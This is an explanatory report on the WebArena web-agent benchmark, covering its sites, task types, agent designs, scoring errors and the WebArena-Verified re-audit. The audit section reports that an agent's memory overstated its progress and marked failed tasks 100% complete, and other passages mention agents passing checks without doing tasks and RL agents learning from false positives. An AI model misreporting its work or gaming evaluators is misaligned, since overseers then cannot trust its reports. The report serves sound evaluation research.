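# Comparing single-prompt, multi-prompt, reasoning-model and reinforcement-learning web agents on WebArena

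## What is WebArena, and which kinds of agent are compared on it?

WebArena is a benchmark for web agents. A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. It reads a page, chooses an action, receives the resulting page, and repeats until it stops. The benchmark has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a shop's administration site, a GitLab server (where programmers store and discuss code), a discussion forum and a map. Programs check the outcome of each task, and an agent's score is its success rate, the share of tasks that pass these checks.

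A group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in 2023. Researchers have since used it to compare different ways of building web agents. Some agents send a language model one prompt at each step, and others divide the work among several prompts. Still others use a model trained to reason at length, or one trained on browser tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own attempts.

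### The sites and the tasks

Tests on the live web are hard to repeat because pages change and many sites block automated visitors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, therefore packaged whole websites as Docker images, bundles of code and data that anyone can run on their own machine and reset in a minute or less. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories and built one site for each of the four most prominent. They added a map as a tool, along with a calculator, a scratchpad, user manuals and an offline copy of the English Wikipedia.

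The sites run real open-source software, listed in *Environment Maps* (2026), and most of their data comes from corresponding real websites. The task counts below come from *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025).

| Site | Software | Contents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Magento storefront | about 90,000 products in over 300 categories | 187 |
| Shop administration (CMS) | Magento admin portal | Magento's official sample data | 182 |
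| GitLab | GitLab Community Edition | 300 code repositories, over 1,000 contributing accounts | 180 |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | the northeastern United States | 109 |
| Forum | Postmill, a Reddit-like program | 95 forums, 127,390 posts | 106 |
| More than one site | | | 48 |

The CMS, or content management system, is the back office of an online shop, where the owner edits products, handles orders and produces sales reports. The agent acts for a customer with more than 35 orders over two years in the shop, an owner who may read and change everything in the CMS, and the maintainer of several popular projects on GitLab. A stored cookie logs the agent into each account, so a phrase like "my latest order" refers to an order in that account.

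Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into three types. Information-seeking tasks require a text answer, such as when the user last bought shampoo, which the agent must find by going through old orders in the shop. Navigation tasks end on a particular page, such as the GitLab list of merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. Tasks of the third type change content or settings. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) gives the example of disabling a product with quality problems in the CMS. A site can have more than one type of task. The CMS also has information-seeking tasks, such as counting successful orders for each month from January to May 2023, and in a demonstration on the WebArena website, an agent creates an empty GitLab repository. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop displays no contact number, so an agent asked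 for one should answer "N/A".

Annotators wrote 241 task templates, which are sentences with blanks, and filled in each template in several ways to get the 812 tasks, a little over three per template. One template reads "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one". Tasks from the same template usually call for similar planning, so the 812 tasks are less varied than 812 separately written ones would be. The amount of work can still differ within a template. "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to make a personal copy of one repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires it to repeat the operation many times.

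Not every published score covers all 812 WebArena tasks. The benchmark collection VisualAgentBench introduced WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks, so that repeated runs would take fewer resources. Much of the work on trained agents uses this subset, though Dihan and colleagues describe a version with 155 tasks. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* keeps the original sites and all the tasks but supplies re-audited task wordings, reference answers and checking programs. The experiments in *Web$hell* (2026) cover only 789 of the Verified tasks because the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 require was no longer available to download.

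### What the agent reads and what it can do

At each step, the agent receives the current page's address, a list of open tabs and the content of the active tab in one of three formats. The HTML is the page's full source code, which is very long. A screenshot is a picture of the page. The accessibility tree is a compact text version that lists the page's elements with their roles and labels. For example, the tree for the CMS start page shown in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) includes the entry "[7]: link 'REPORTS'". To follow this link, the agent outputs a click command with the number 7, so it doesn't need to locate the link on a screen.

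WebArena originally had twelve browser actions. An agent can click, hover, type, press a key combination or scroll; open, close or switch tabs; go to an address, back or forward; or do nothing. A separate stop command ends the attempt and gives the answer if the task needs one.

Researchers vary how the agent sees pages, which actions it can take and how large its budget is. In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed hovering, tab switching and scrolling and gave the model the whole page at once, because they had observed agents scrolling aimlessly. Dihan and colleagues allow scrolling only when the page is too long for the model's input. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task, where a step is one cycle of reading the page and taking one action, while Dihan and colleagues set a search budget of 20. Everything around the model (prompts, page format, permitted actions,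 memory, tools and budgets) is usually called the harness. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses may read different text and have different actions available on the same task.

### One task, step by step

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the CMS task "What are the top three best selling products in Jan. 2023?" as its worked example. The agent starts on the dashboard, the CMS's front page, which already displays a table headed "Bestsellers" with columns for product, price and quantity. This table is visible in the accessibility tree reproduced in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024). It can mislead the agent because it reflects recent purchases, not those from January 2023. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered a similar question about 2022 directly from the table.

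The right answer requires a report. The route below follows Gan and colleagues, with details of the menus from *WONDERBREAD* (2024), a dataset that includes human-written instructions for a closely related question about the best-selling brand of early 2022:

1. Click "Reports" in the menu on the left.
2. Click "Bestsellers" under the heading "Products".
3. Set the period to "Month".
4. Enter 01/01/23 as the start date.
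5. Enter 01/31/23 as the end date.
6. Click "Show Report".
7. Read the three products from the resulting table and stop, giving their names as the answer.

With one action per step, the task takes seven steps. The record of the pages, actions and final answer is called a trajectory. None of the steps is hard for a person who knows the software, but an agent can go wrong at any of them. On a related task about a February sales report, Gan and colleagues recorded a run in which the agent entered the dates and then stopped without running the report. On the January task itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in one run and succeeded in a matched run whose prompt also described the route.

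### Four kinds of agent on the same task

A single-prompt agent can take many steps, but it makes one model call per step and always uses the same prompt template. In Zhou and colleagues' baseline, the template contains general rules, the list of actions and two worked examples, followed by slots for the task, the accessibility tree, the page address, the open tabs and the previous action. On the January task, the harness fills in this template seven times, first with the dashboard, then with the page after the first click, and so on.

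Yang and colleagues give a formal version of the idea:

π(g(a) | h) = π_LLM(a | f(h))

Here h is the history of everything the agent has observed so far, f is a fixed rule that turns the history into a prompt, a is the model's output, and g is a fixed rule that turns the output into a browser command. The left side is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing commands, and the right side is the model's distribution over outputs. Because f and g are fixed, the model makes every decision in a single call. The agent can still plan. In AgentOccam, the model can output "branch" to add a sub-plan and "prune" to abandon one, just as it outputs a click, and the plan becomes part of the next prompt.

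A multi-prompt agent uses several model calls with different prompts. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), for example, has a planner and an executor. When asked for a shipping report from 08/05/2022 to 03/01/2023, the planner writes a short list of steps in words: open the Reports section and choose Shipping, enter the two dates, and click "Show Report". The executor turns each step into clicks and keystrokes on particular page elements. The January task would divide in much the same way.

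Gan and colleagues divide the work between prompts differently. After every browser action, one prompt compares the page before and after to judge whether the action had its intended effect, and returns yes, partial or no. Another prompt updates a written memory of verified facts, obstacles and next steps, which is included in the next action prompt. Seven steps therefore take about twenty model calls. Dihan and colleagues' tree search is also a multi-prompt method. One prompt proposes several candidate actions, another scores them, and the harness can return the browser to an earlier page to try a candidate it skipped.

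A reasoning-model agent differs in its model rather than its harness. The model's developers have trained it to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Older models also write a few sentences of reasoning when prompted to, as in one of the two baseline prompts in the original WebArena paper, but the training makes a model work through a problem at length, with alternatives and checks. On the January dashboard, it might reason that the Bestsellers table has no dates, that the table may therefore cover a period other than the month in question, and that the Reports section probably lets the user choose dates. It would then click "Reports", the same action that a lucky or well-instructed ordinary model would output.

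An RL agent learns from its own attempts at web tasks. If the January question, or one like it, is among the training tasks, the agent tries it repeatedly. Attempts that copy names from the dashboard give a wrong answer and receive a reward of 0, while attempts that run the report and give the right names receive 1. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actions in the rewarded attempts more likely. In this simple scheme, the reward arrives only after the last step, so it doesn't show which of the seven actions mattered. After training, the agent can run with a single prompt per step, and anything it has learned about Magento's menus is in the weights. WebRL and WebAgent-R1, which Gan and colleagues cite, are agents of this kind.

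Some web agents are trained on browser data without reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, the model learns to imitate recorded successful trajectories, with no attempts of its own and no reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a method in which the model proposes alternatives to a recorded action and explains why the recorded one is better. The model is then trained on that explanation, also without a reward.

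An agent can belong to more than one of the four kinds. "Single-prompt" and "multi-prompt" describe the harness, whereas "reasoning model" and "RL agent" describe how the model was trained. Either harness can therefore use a reasoning model or a model trained by RL on web tasks. The last two labels also overlap, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. An RL agent differs in that its rewards came from web tasks.

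Many of the strongest systems combine approaches. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, reports WebArena scores of 71.6% for OpAgent, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 71.2% for ColorBrowserAgent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5. Both add components such as search or memory to a reasoning model, so the survey attributes each score to the model and harness together.

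### The human baseline

Papers on WebArena often compare their scores with a human success rate of 78.24% (133 of 170 tasks). Zhou and colleagues drew one task from each of 170 templates and gave these tasks to five computer science graduate students, whose instructions were largely the same as those in the agents' prompt. The students took 110 seconds per task on average and did somewhat worse on information-seeking tasks (74.68%) than on the rest (81.32%).

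People could score higher than this figure. About half of the students' failures were slips, such as misreading the request and giving a distance instead of a travel time, giving a name but forgetting the email address, or leaving part of a product form empty. A careful person could have avoided most of these by checking their answers. The students were also not specialists in every tool, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other groups might perform differently, since some tasks require knowledge of merge requests or a complicated CMS. A shop manager who runs Magento reports every week would presumably do better on the 182 CMS tasks. The automatic check may also have rejected some correct human answers, as it sometimes does with correct agent answers.

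The human sample is also small. With 170 attempts, chance alone gives the human figure a range of roughly 72% to 84%, and 71 of the 241 templates were not sampled. The sample also counts each template once, while the full benchmark gives more weight to templates with many tasks. OpAgent's 71.6% is less than seven points below the human figure, but the two numbers come from different sets of tasks.

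## How is a run scored, and how often is the score wrong?

WebArena's evaluators check only the outcome of a run, so two agents that change the same setting through different menus both succeed. They score each task 1 or 0, with no partial credit.

An evaluator can reject a task that the agent completed (a false negative) or accept one that it didn't (a false positive). Researchers have found both errors on WebArena. They know more about false negatives because the two human audits of individual runs looked only at runs the evaluator had marked as failures.

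### The original evaluators

When a task asks for a text answer, one of three functions compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues define them as follows:

- `exact_match` gives 1 only if the answer is identical to the reference.
- `must_include` gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model, originally GPT-4, whether the answer means the same as the reference. The prompt presents the job as grading a student, and the model replies "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". Only "correct" gives 1.

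*Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates browsers and other software, counts 176 tasks that use `must_include` and 45 that use `exact_match`. Zhou and colleagues count 82 tasks that need GPT-4 as a judge.

For tasks that end on a particular page or change something on a site, the annotators instead wrote small programs to check the result. Each program fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's API, or a line of JavaScript that selects a page element, then applies `exact_match` or `must_include` to that content.

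In one CMS task, the agent must find the customer with the most cancellations. The reference answer is "Samantha Jones" and the scoring function is `exact_match`, so "The customer is Samantha Jones" scores 0. In another CMS task, the agent must find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. This task has two `must_include` checks, one for the name and one for the address, so the answer can use any wording but must contain both.

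One GitLab task, opening the merge requests assigned to the user, needs no text answer. The program compares the address of the page where the run ended with the address of the merge-request list filtered by the user's account name. A forum task asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York. The program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains the name of the right forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC".

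The shop task from the previous section asks for a contact number that the shop doesn't display, and its reference answer is "N/A". The agent passes if it gives that answer or an equivalent one. The judge's `fuzzy_match` prompt includes a line explaining that "N/A" means the task is not achievable.

Two people wrote a reference answer for each information-seeking question, and a third decided when they disagreed. Even so, later users of the benchmark found many errors.

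### Tasks whose right answer is "N/A"

Based on the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report, 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks are impossible because the site lacks the necessary information or function, or the user lacks permission. These tasks test whether an agent admits that it can't do something or makes up an answer.

How often an agent passes the impossible tasks depends heavily on one sentence in its prompt that tells it to answer "N/A" if it believes the task is impossible. With this sentence, GPT-4 answered "N/A" on 28 of the 36 impossible tasks, but also on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without it, GPT-4 answered "N/A" on only 16 of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. Correct "N/A" answers made up 28 of its 95 successes with the sentence and 16 of 117 without it.

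When an agent gives up on more than half of the tasks it could have done, a correct "N/A" is weak evidence that it understood the task. The effect matters less for current agents, which succeed on several hundred tasks. But 36 tasks are 4.4% of the benchmark, and many published differences between agents are no larger than that.

### Correct answers that the evaluators reject

Yang and colleagues reviewed the evaluators while building AgentOccam and found several kinds of false negative. One forum task requires the agent to announce a meeting and its date. The keyword was "Dec 15th", so a post with "December 15th" failed. Some reference answers contained typing errors that the agent had to reproduce exactly, but a competent language model tends to correct them. The judge in `fuzzy_match` also sometimes called an answer "partially correct" when it had more detail than the reference.

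They repaired the evaluators. The repairs would have given their own agent an advantage over older published scores, so they reran SteP, an earlier WebArena agent, with the same repairs.

*Surfer 2* reports a manual review that corrected 71 tasks, about 9% of the benchmark. The errors included wrong quantities, prices and names in the reference data and spelling mistakes in the task wordings. The paper also replaced all string matching with a vote by five GPT-4.1 judges on each answer.

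As a result, "success rate on WebArena" can mean several things. One paper may use the original evaluators, another its own repaired versions, and a third a panel of language models. A reader needs to know which scorer produced each published score before comparing them.

### How WebArena-Verified scores a run

WebArena-Verified, the re-audited release, is the most thorough attempt to fix the scoring. ServiceNow, a business software company, replaced every evaluator with one that uses neither a language model nor substring matching.

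ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* uses task 108 as its example. The task asks for the number of successful orders in the CMS for each month from January to May 2023. The agent can't answer in free text. It has to return a JSON object, which is text with named fields, and there are four of them:

- the type of task the agent thinks it performed (retrieve, navigate or change something)
- a status, which is either success or a specific error
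- the data it retrieved
- an explanation if something went wrong

In the example, the agent labels the task "retrieve", reports success and gives five pairs of months and counts. The evaluator then applies type-aware normalisation, converting each value to a standard form for its type (month or number) before comparing.

| Month in the agent's answer | Count in the agent's answer | After normalisation |
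|---|---|---|
| Jan | 12 | january, 12.0 |
| Feb | 7 | february, 7.0 |
| March | 5 | march, 5.0 |
| April | 9 | april, 9.0 |
| May | 5 | may, 5.0 |

The agent mixed short and full month names, so a literal comparison would have marked its answer wrong. After normalisation, its list matches the expected list and the run scores 1. The same method handles dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates.

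The evaluator uses recorded network traffic to check navigation and changes to a site. While the agent works, the harness saves every request the browser sends to the site, including its address, its method (whether the request fetches or submits something) and the server's response code. For example, to pass the task "Open my todos page" on GitLab, the agent must label its work as navigation, and the record must show that the browser went to the to-do page.

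The old programs looked for particular elements in a page, so a change in the page's layout could break them. The traffic record avoids this problem and lets researchers rescore an old run without restarting the websites, which they can't do with an evaluator that inspects a live database. Each result includes a version number and checksums (short codes computed from the evaluator and the task data), so two teams can confirm that they used the same scorer.

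Some tasks were themselves ambiguous. Task 10 asks for the "full address" of US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version lists name, state and zip code as the required fields. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1*, which documents the new task format, quotes an agent from the public leaderboard that gave a long address for Buffalo-Niagara airport and stated that it was the only one. The sample answer in the new format has two airports, so clearer instructions about the address would not have made that agent's answer right.

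The status field replaces the single answer "N/A" with separate codes, such as "not found" and "permission denied". An agent now has to give the right reason for a refusal.

In the audit's main reported result, ServiceNow found a modest reduction in false negatives, about 11% on one baseline agent. Read literally, this means roughly one in nine of that agent's wrongly rejected runs became a pass. It does not mean the success rate rose by 11 points, and the figure can't be used to correct the scores of other agents, which may write their answers differently.

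#### The size of the Hard subset

The release also includes WebArena-Verified Hard, a smaller set of difficult tasks for cheaper testing. Its size differs between sources. In an abstract for a December 2025 workshop, ServiceNow reported 137 tasks and a cost reduction of 83%, which matches the share of tasks left out. ServiceNow lists 258 tasks in both its documentation page, *Hard Subset*, and the software package it released in 2026. It probably enlarged the subset between the workshop paper and the release. Anyone who downloads the subset today gets 258 tasks, so that is the number to use. The saving is then about 68% if cost is proportional to the number of tasks.

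ServiceNow estimated the difficulty of each task from the trajectories of eight agents, using a statistical model of how the chance of success changes with the number of steps. It then took up to three hard tasks from each category on each site, or two if the category was easy. The subset includes all 48 tasks that span several sites, but excludes tasks that use only the map because of what the documentation calls contamination issues.

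Only 48.1% of the tasks in the "Hard" subset have a predicted success rate of 20% or less. Still, an agent will normally score lower on this subset than on all 812 tasks, and a score labeled only "WebArena-Verified" may come from either set.

### A human audit of WebArena-Lite

Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite in four settings and had people check the evaluator's verdicts. In every setting, the agent used the action-checking and memory prompts described in the previous section, and in two it also received Guide Text, a description of the route through the site. Each setting had a budget of either 15 or 25 steps.

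The original evaluator first scored every run. Human reviewers then checked the runs it marked as failures and changed the score to a success if the evidence showed the agent had completed the task.

| Setting | Accepted by the evaluator | After human review | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| Memory and Guide Text, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
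| Memory, 25 steps | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| Memory and Guide Text, 25 steps | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

The reviewers found that 47 of the evaluator's 468 failure verdicts, or about one in ten, were wrong. Correcting them raised the success rate by an average of 7.12 percentage points per setting. The evaluator had missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the tasks that the reviewers judged the agent to have completed.

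These numbers depend on what the reviewers chose to correct. They accepted answers that had the same meaning in a different format, included harmless extra text, or listed items in a different order when the task didn't specify an order. They also accepted successful changes to a site that a final string check had missed. They rejected half-completed forms, actions the agent planned but never took, and answers the agent inferred without seeing them on a page.

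They also ranked the evidence, with the state of the website first, followed by screenshots from before and after each action, the record of whether the action worked, and the final answer. The agent's written memory came last and could never override the state of the site. This rule was necessary because the memory often overstated the agent's progress. In seven of the failed runs in the best setting, the memory listed the task as 100% complete.

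An agent can do the work and still fail. One task asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent had found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but it then wrote its final command in an invalid form several times. When it finally stopped correctly, the system still recorded an execution error. By contrast, the reviewers left the unfinished February sales report from the previous section marked as a failure.

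### Why the remaining runs failed

After correction, the best setting still had 102 failures. In each failed run, the reviewers looked for the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that seriously reduced the chance of finishing within the budget. They gave each run one main label.

| First consequential error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without learning anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
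| Running out of steps before reaching the needed page | 13 | 12.7% |
| Answering before finding the evidence | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid action format | 9 | 8.8% |
| Form or edit not completed or not saved | 8 | 7.8% |
| Repeating exactly the same action | 7 | 6.9% |
| Wrong value, person, product or place | 6 | 5.9% |
| Click that changed nothing | 4 | 3.9% |
| Repeating similar searches | 3 | 2.9% |
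| Unsupported guess | 3 | 2.9% |
| Moving in a loop between pages | 2 | 2.0% |
| Other | 2 | 2.0% |

In 44 of the 102 runs (43%), the agent failed because it kept scrolling, repeating actions or searches, or looping through pages when this didn't help. Only six runs began to fail because the agent picked the wrong item. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, and most of these errors don't look like failures to understand shops or sales reports.

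Part of the result may be due to the harness. AgentOccam's harness has no scroll action, so an agent using it couldn't get stuck scrolling, though it might get stuck in some other way.

The reviewers also measured how far each run got before it failed. They divided task *i* into *m* subgoals that they could verify from the site, and defined progress after step *t* as the share of subgoals met at that point:

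P_i(t) = (1/m_i) Σ_k z_{i,k,t}

Here z is 1 if subgoal *k* is met after step *t* and 0 if it isn't. Progress can fall, for example when an agent overwrites a correct entry. Forty of the failed runs used all 25 steps and left enough evidence to analyse. Each run's highest verified progress averaged 56.2% across these forty. None reached 100%, but eight reached at least 80%, so a run can score 0 even when the agent did most of the task.

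The agent's estimates of its own progress rose fastest early in a task. The first action added 23.6 points on average, the second 19.0 and the sixth only 4.2. The estimates were available for only 91 of the 165 tasks, and they came from the same memory that sometimes marked unfinished tasks as complete, so they are better evidence of when the agent made progress than of how much it made.

The audit has other limits. Each setting was run only once per task, so the counts include an unknown amount of luck. The reviewers followed fixed rules, but their labels are still judgements. They corrected the scores for GPT-5.5 but not for Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model tested in the same paper. Comparing GPT-5.5's corrected scores with Qwen's uncorrected ones would exaggerate the difference between the models.

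The most important limit is that nobody reviewed the 192 runs that the evaluator had accepted. The number of tasks an agent really completed is

completed = accepted − false positives + false negatives

and the audit measured only the last term. If, say, five of the 51 accepted runs in the best setting were false positives, the corrected figure of 63 would fall to 58. The corrected scores are better described as an upper estimate than as the true success rate.

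### A second estimate of false negatives

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Of the 23 from WebArena, five (21.7%) were actually completed tasks. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in the books forum, that recommend a single book.

This is twice the rate in the WebArena-Lite audit. But with only 23 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, so the two results are compatible. The runs also came from different agents. Dong and colleagues took them from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web agent trajectories for testing automatic evaluators. According to Gan and colleagues, the AgentRewardBench project had already concluded that rule-based evaluators can understate how often agents succeed.

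All five WebArena errors came from string matching on answers. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failed runs on WorkArena, a benchmark whose evaluators check records and fields in business software. This fits the idea that text answers are the main source of false negatives, although 24 runs are too few to rule out a 10% error rate.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, first judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On these harder cases, one human group considered 20.2% of the failure verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%, compared with 13.5% for GPT-5.5 and 7.7% for Claude Sonnet. People who look at the same screenshots can therefore disagree about whether an agent did what the user asked. Even a perfect checking program would leave some uncertainty in a WebArena score,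 because the tasks are sometimes open to interpretation.

### Uncompleted tasks that the evaluators accept

The main evidence on false positives comes from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025). They wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten, including WebArena. The checklist distinguishes task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means a positive verdict indicates success.

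One study found that WebArena overestimates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, because of weak string matching and a language-model judge that nobody had properly tested. It also showed that an agent can pass some of the checks without doing the tasks. If the overestimate is in percentage points, it is smaller than the 5.45 to 8.49 points that human review added to scores on WebArena-Lite. These errors are in opposite directions, so they may partly cancel out in an agent's total score, but not on individual tasks. The two studies also used different runs, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable net error.

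False positives can also happen by accident in navigation tasks. The original evaluator checks the page where the run ended, and an agent can end up there for the wrong reason. ServiceNow describes one agent that runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right page, and another that is on the right page when it gives up looking for a piece of information. The original evaluator passes both. Under the new answer format, agents must therefore report the task type and status, because an agent that misunderstood the request will usually get at least one of them wrong.

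### Language models as judges

Unlike string matching, a language-model judge can accept "2 hours 58 minutes" when the reference answer is "2h58min". To test this ability, Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated 900 pairs of dates and 900 pairs of durations in various formats, some equivalent and some not, and GPT-4 judged every pair correctly.

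Zhu and colleagues give an example where the judge accepted a wrong answer. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport, and the right answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53.

The two findings are compatible. The dates and durations tested whether the judge recognises one value in two formats, which is what about 60% of the tasks that need a judge require. The airport answer requires the judge to add two numbers and compare the sum with the reference, and a judge that is excellent at matching formats can still get this wrong. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably do the addition correctly.

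Replacing the judge with a newer model would make scores from different years harder to compare, because they would come from different judges. Voting helps only partly, because the five judges in *Surfer 2* are all copies of GPT-4.1 and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If each judge were wrong on 10% of the answers and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on less than 1%, but shared mistakes reduce that benefit.

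A judge's verdicts also depend on the evidence it is given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5's verdict changed on 12 runs and Claude Sonnet's on 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. A judge given only the final answer and a log of actions will therefore miss some tasks that the agent completed.

### State left over from earlier tasks

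Many WebArena tasks change the sites. An agent may place an order, write a forum post or add a member to a GitLab project, and the next task then starts from the changed site. If one task buys something in the shop, the right answer to a later question about "my latest order" changes but the reference answer doesn't, so the evaluator rejects a correct answer. The evaluator can also accept a failed run. If an earlier run has already made the change that a task asks for, a program that checks only the final state will pass the task even if the agent did nothing.

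The remedy is to reset the sites to their original state. Zhou and colleagues note that tasks that only read information don't need a reset. Each task in the original data has a field for whether the sites need a reset, but ServiceNow found that the field is set to "false" for all 812 tasks, so a harness that relied on it would never reset anything. Researchers have to decide when to reset the sites, and the decision can affect the score.

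Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes whether a benchmark clears all leftover data before each new task. Clearing it only at the start may not be enough, since Gan and colleagues reset the sites before evaluation and still report at least one task whose result may have been affected by the run before it. Nobody has measured how many WebArena verdicts are wrong for this reason. The effect could be larger for better agents, because they complete more of the tasks that change data on the sites.

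Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the sites' limits on how often a user can act kept agents from completing tasks. A person would seldom reach such a limit, but an agent that works through a hundred forum tasks in a row on the same account might, so the order and speed of a test can change the result.

### Do the errors affect all kinds of agent equally?

If the evaluator made the same share of mistakes for every agent, comparisons would be fairly safe. Suppose an agent really completes a share *t* of the tasks, the evaluator rejects a share α of the completed ones and accepts a share β of the rest. The measured success rate is then

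s = t(1 − α) + (1 − t)β

If α and β are the same for two agents, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by (1 − α − β). The measured gap is smaller than the true one, but the better agent still scores higher.

If the evaluator's error rate differs between agents, their ranking can change. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of the tasks and there are no false positives. If the evaluator rejects 10% of one agent's completed tasks and 20% of the other's, the agents score 54% and 48%, a six-point difference caused entirely by evaluator errors.

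The WebArena-Lite audit shows that scoring error rates can vary this much even for the same model. With memory alone, GPT-5.5 scored 49 successes at 15 steps and only 43 at 25 steps, so the longer budget appeared harmful. Human review changed the counts to 58 and 57. Scoring errors accounted for almost all of the original difference, although some of it could be chance because each task was run only once.

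If scoring error rates differ between kinds of agent, answer format is the most likely reason. A prompted agent's answer format depends on its prompt. One of the worked examples in Zhou and colleagues' baseline prompt ends with just a price, which encourages brief answers. A harness without such an example may get full sentences from the same model. Long answers do badly under `exact_match`, but under `must_include`, which more tasks use, they do no worse than short ones and perhaps better. A multi-prompt agent could use a separate prompt to tidy up its final answer, which would raise its score without making it any better at finding the answer.

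RL agents have a larger advantage if their reward during training comes from the same evaluator that later scores them. An attempt then earns a reward only if the answer is in a form the evaluator accepts, so the agent learns the format together with the task. It may also learn from false positives, because the training algorithm can't distinguish them from real successes. Gan and colleagues note that researchers commonly measure the gains of trained agents with the same automatic signals they used during development. Behaviour cloning has a similar effect if researchers use the evaluator's scores to choose which trajectories the agent imitates.

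More capable models, including reasoning models, could lose points where the reference answer is wrong, since they are more likely to correct a spelling error or notice that a number doesn't add up. Language-model judges could also favour agents built on the same model as the judge, since earlier studies cited by Gan and colleagues found that such judges tend to prefer their own outputs.

All of this is plausible, but none of the audits above tested it. Gan and colleagues studied one model in four settings that all use several prompts. ServiceNow reports its reduction in false negatives for only one baseline agent, and Dong and colleagues have only 23 WebArena failures, too few to divide by kind of agent. To test it directly, people could review a sample of both accepted and rejected runs from all four kinds of agent, without knowing which agent produced each run.

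Indirect evidence suggests that the errors aren't equally large everywhere. If the evaluator rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of every agent's completed tasks, as it did for GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, and never passed a failed one, a perfect agent would score only 75% to 85%. The best systems score above 71% on the full benchmark, so at those rejection rates they would have to be completing 84% to 95% of the tasks, which would be surprising. More likely, the evaluator wrongly rejects fewer of their answers than it did of GPT-5.5's, or their scores come from repaired evaluators or include some false positives.

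WebArena-Verified should reduce these differences because every agent has to answer in the same explicit JSON format, but that requirement could also introduce a new one. ServiceNow argues that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON, which is true of large general models. A small model trained to end its runs with a short plain answer may have more trouble, and would need new training or a harness that converts its answers for a fair comparison.

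## How well does an agent do with one prompt per step?

When WebArena came out in 2023, single-prompt agents completed between 5% and 14% of its tasks. A year later, a single-prompt agent completed 43.1%. Better models account for some of the rise, but most came from changes to the text the model reads and the actions it can choose.

### The prompt and the reply

The table below shortens the prompt that Zhou and colleagues gave their baseline agents. The task stays the same throughout an attempt, while the page, address and previous action change at every step. These four rows show the content of one of the prompt's worked examples.

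| Part of the prompt | Shortened content |
|---|---|
| Role | You are an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. |
| Actions | `click [id]`, `type [id] [content]`, `goto [url]`, `go_back`, `stop [answer]` and others |
| Impossible tasks | If you think the task can't be done, answer "N/A". |
| Rules | Give one valid action at a time, reason before acting, and stop when you have finished. |
| Worked examples | Two pages, each with a task and a good reply |
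| Task | Find the price of an HP inkjet fax machine. |
| Page | [1744] link "HP Inkjet Fax Machine", [1749] text "$279.49", [1757] button "Add to Cart" |
| Address | The shop's page for office electronics |
| Previous action | None |

In its reply, the model reasons in a sentence or two that the page lists the right product and its price, then gives one command, `stop [$279.49]`. If the command had been a click, the harness would have carried it out in the browser and updated the last three rows for the new page. The harness ends an attempt early after three invalid actions in a row, or when the agent repeats an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

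A language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent has only the information that the harness puts into the prompt. In this baseline, the only record of earlier steps is the previous action, so an agent comparing two pages can't see the first while it reads the second. Even that record may not help. GPT-4 repeatedly typed "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words, although both the page and the previous action showed this.

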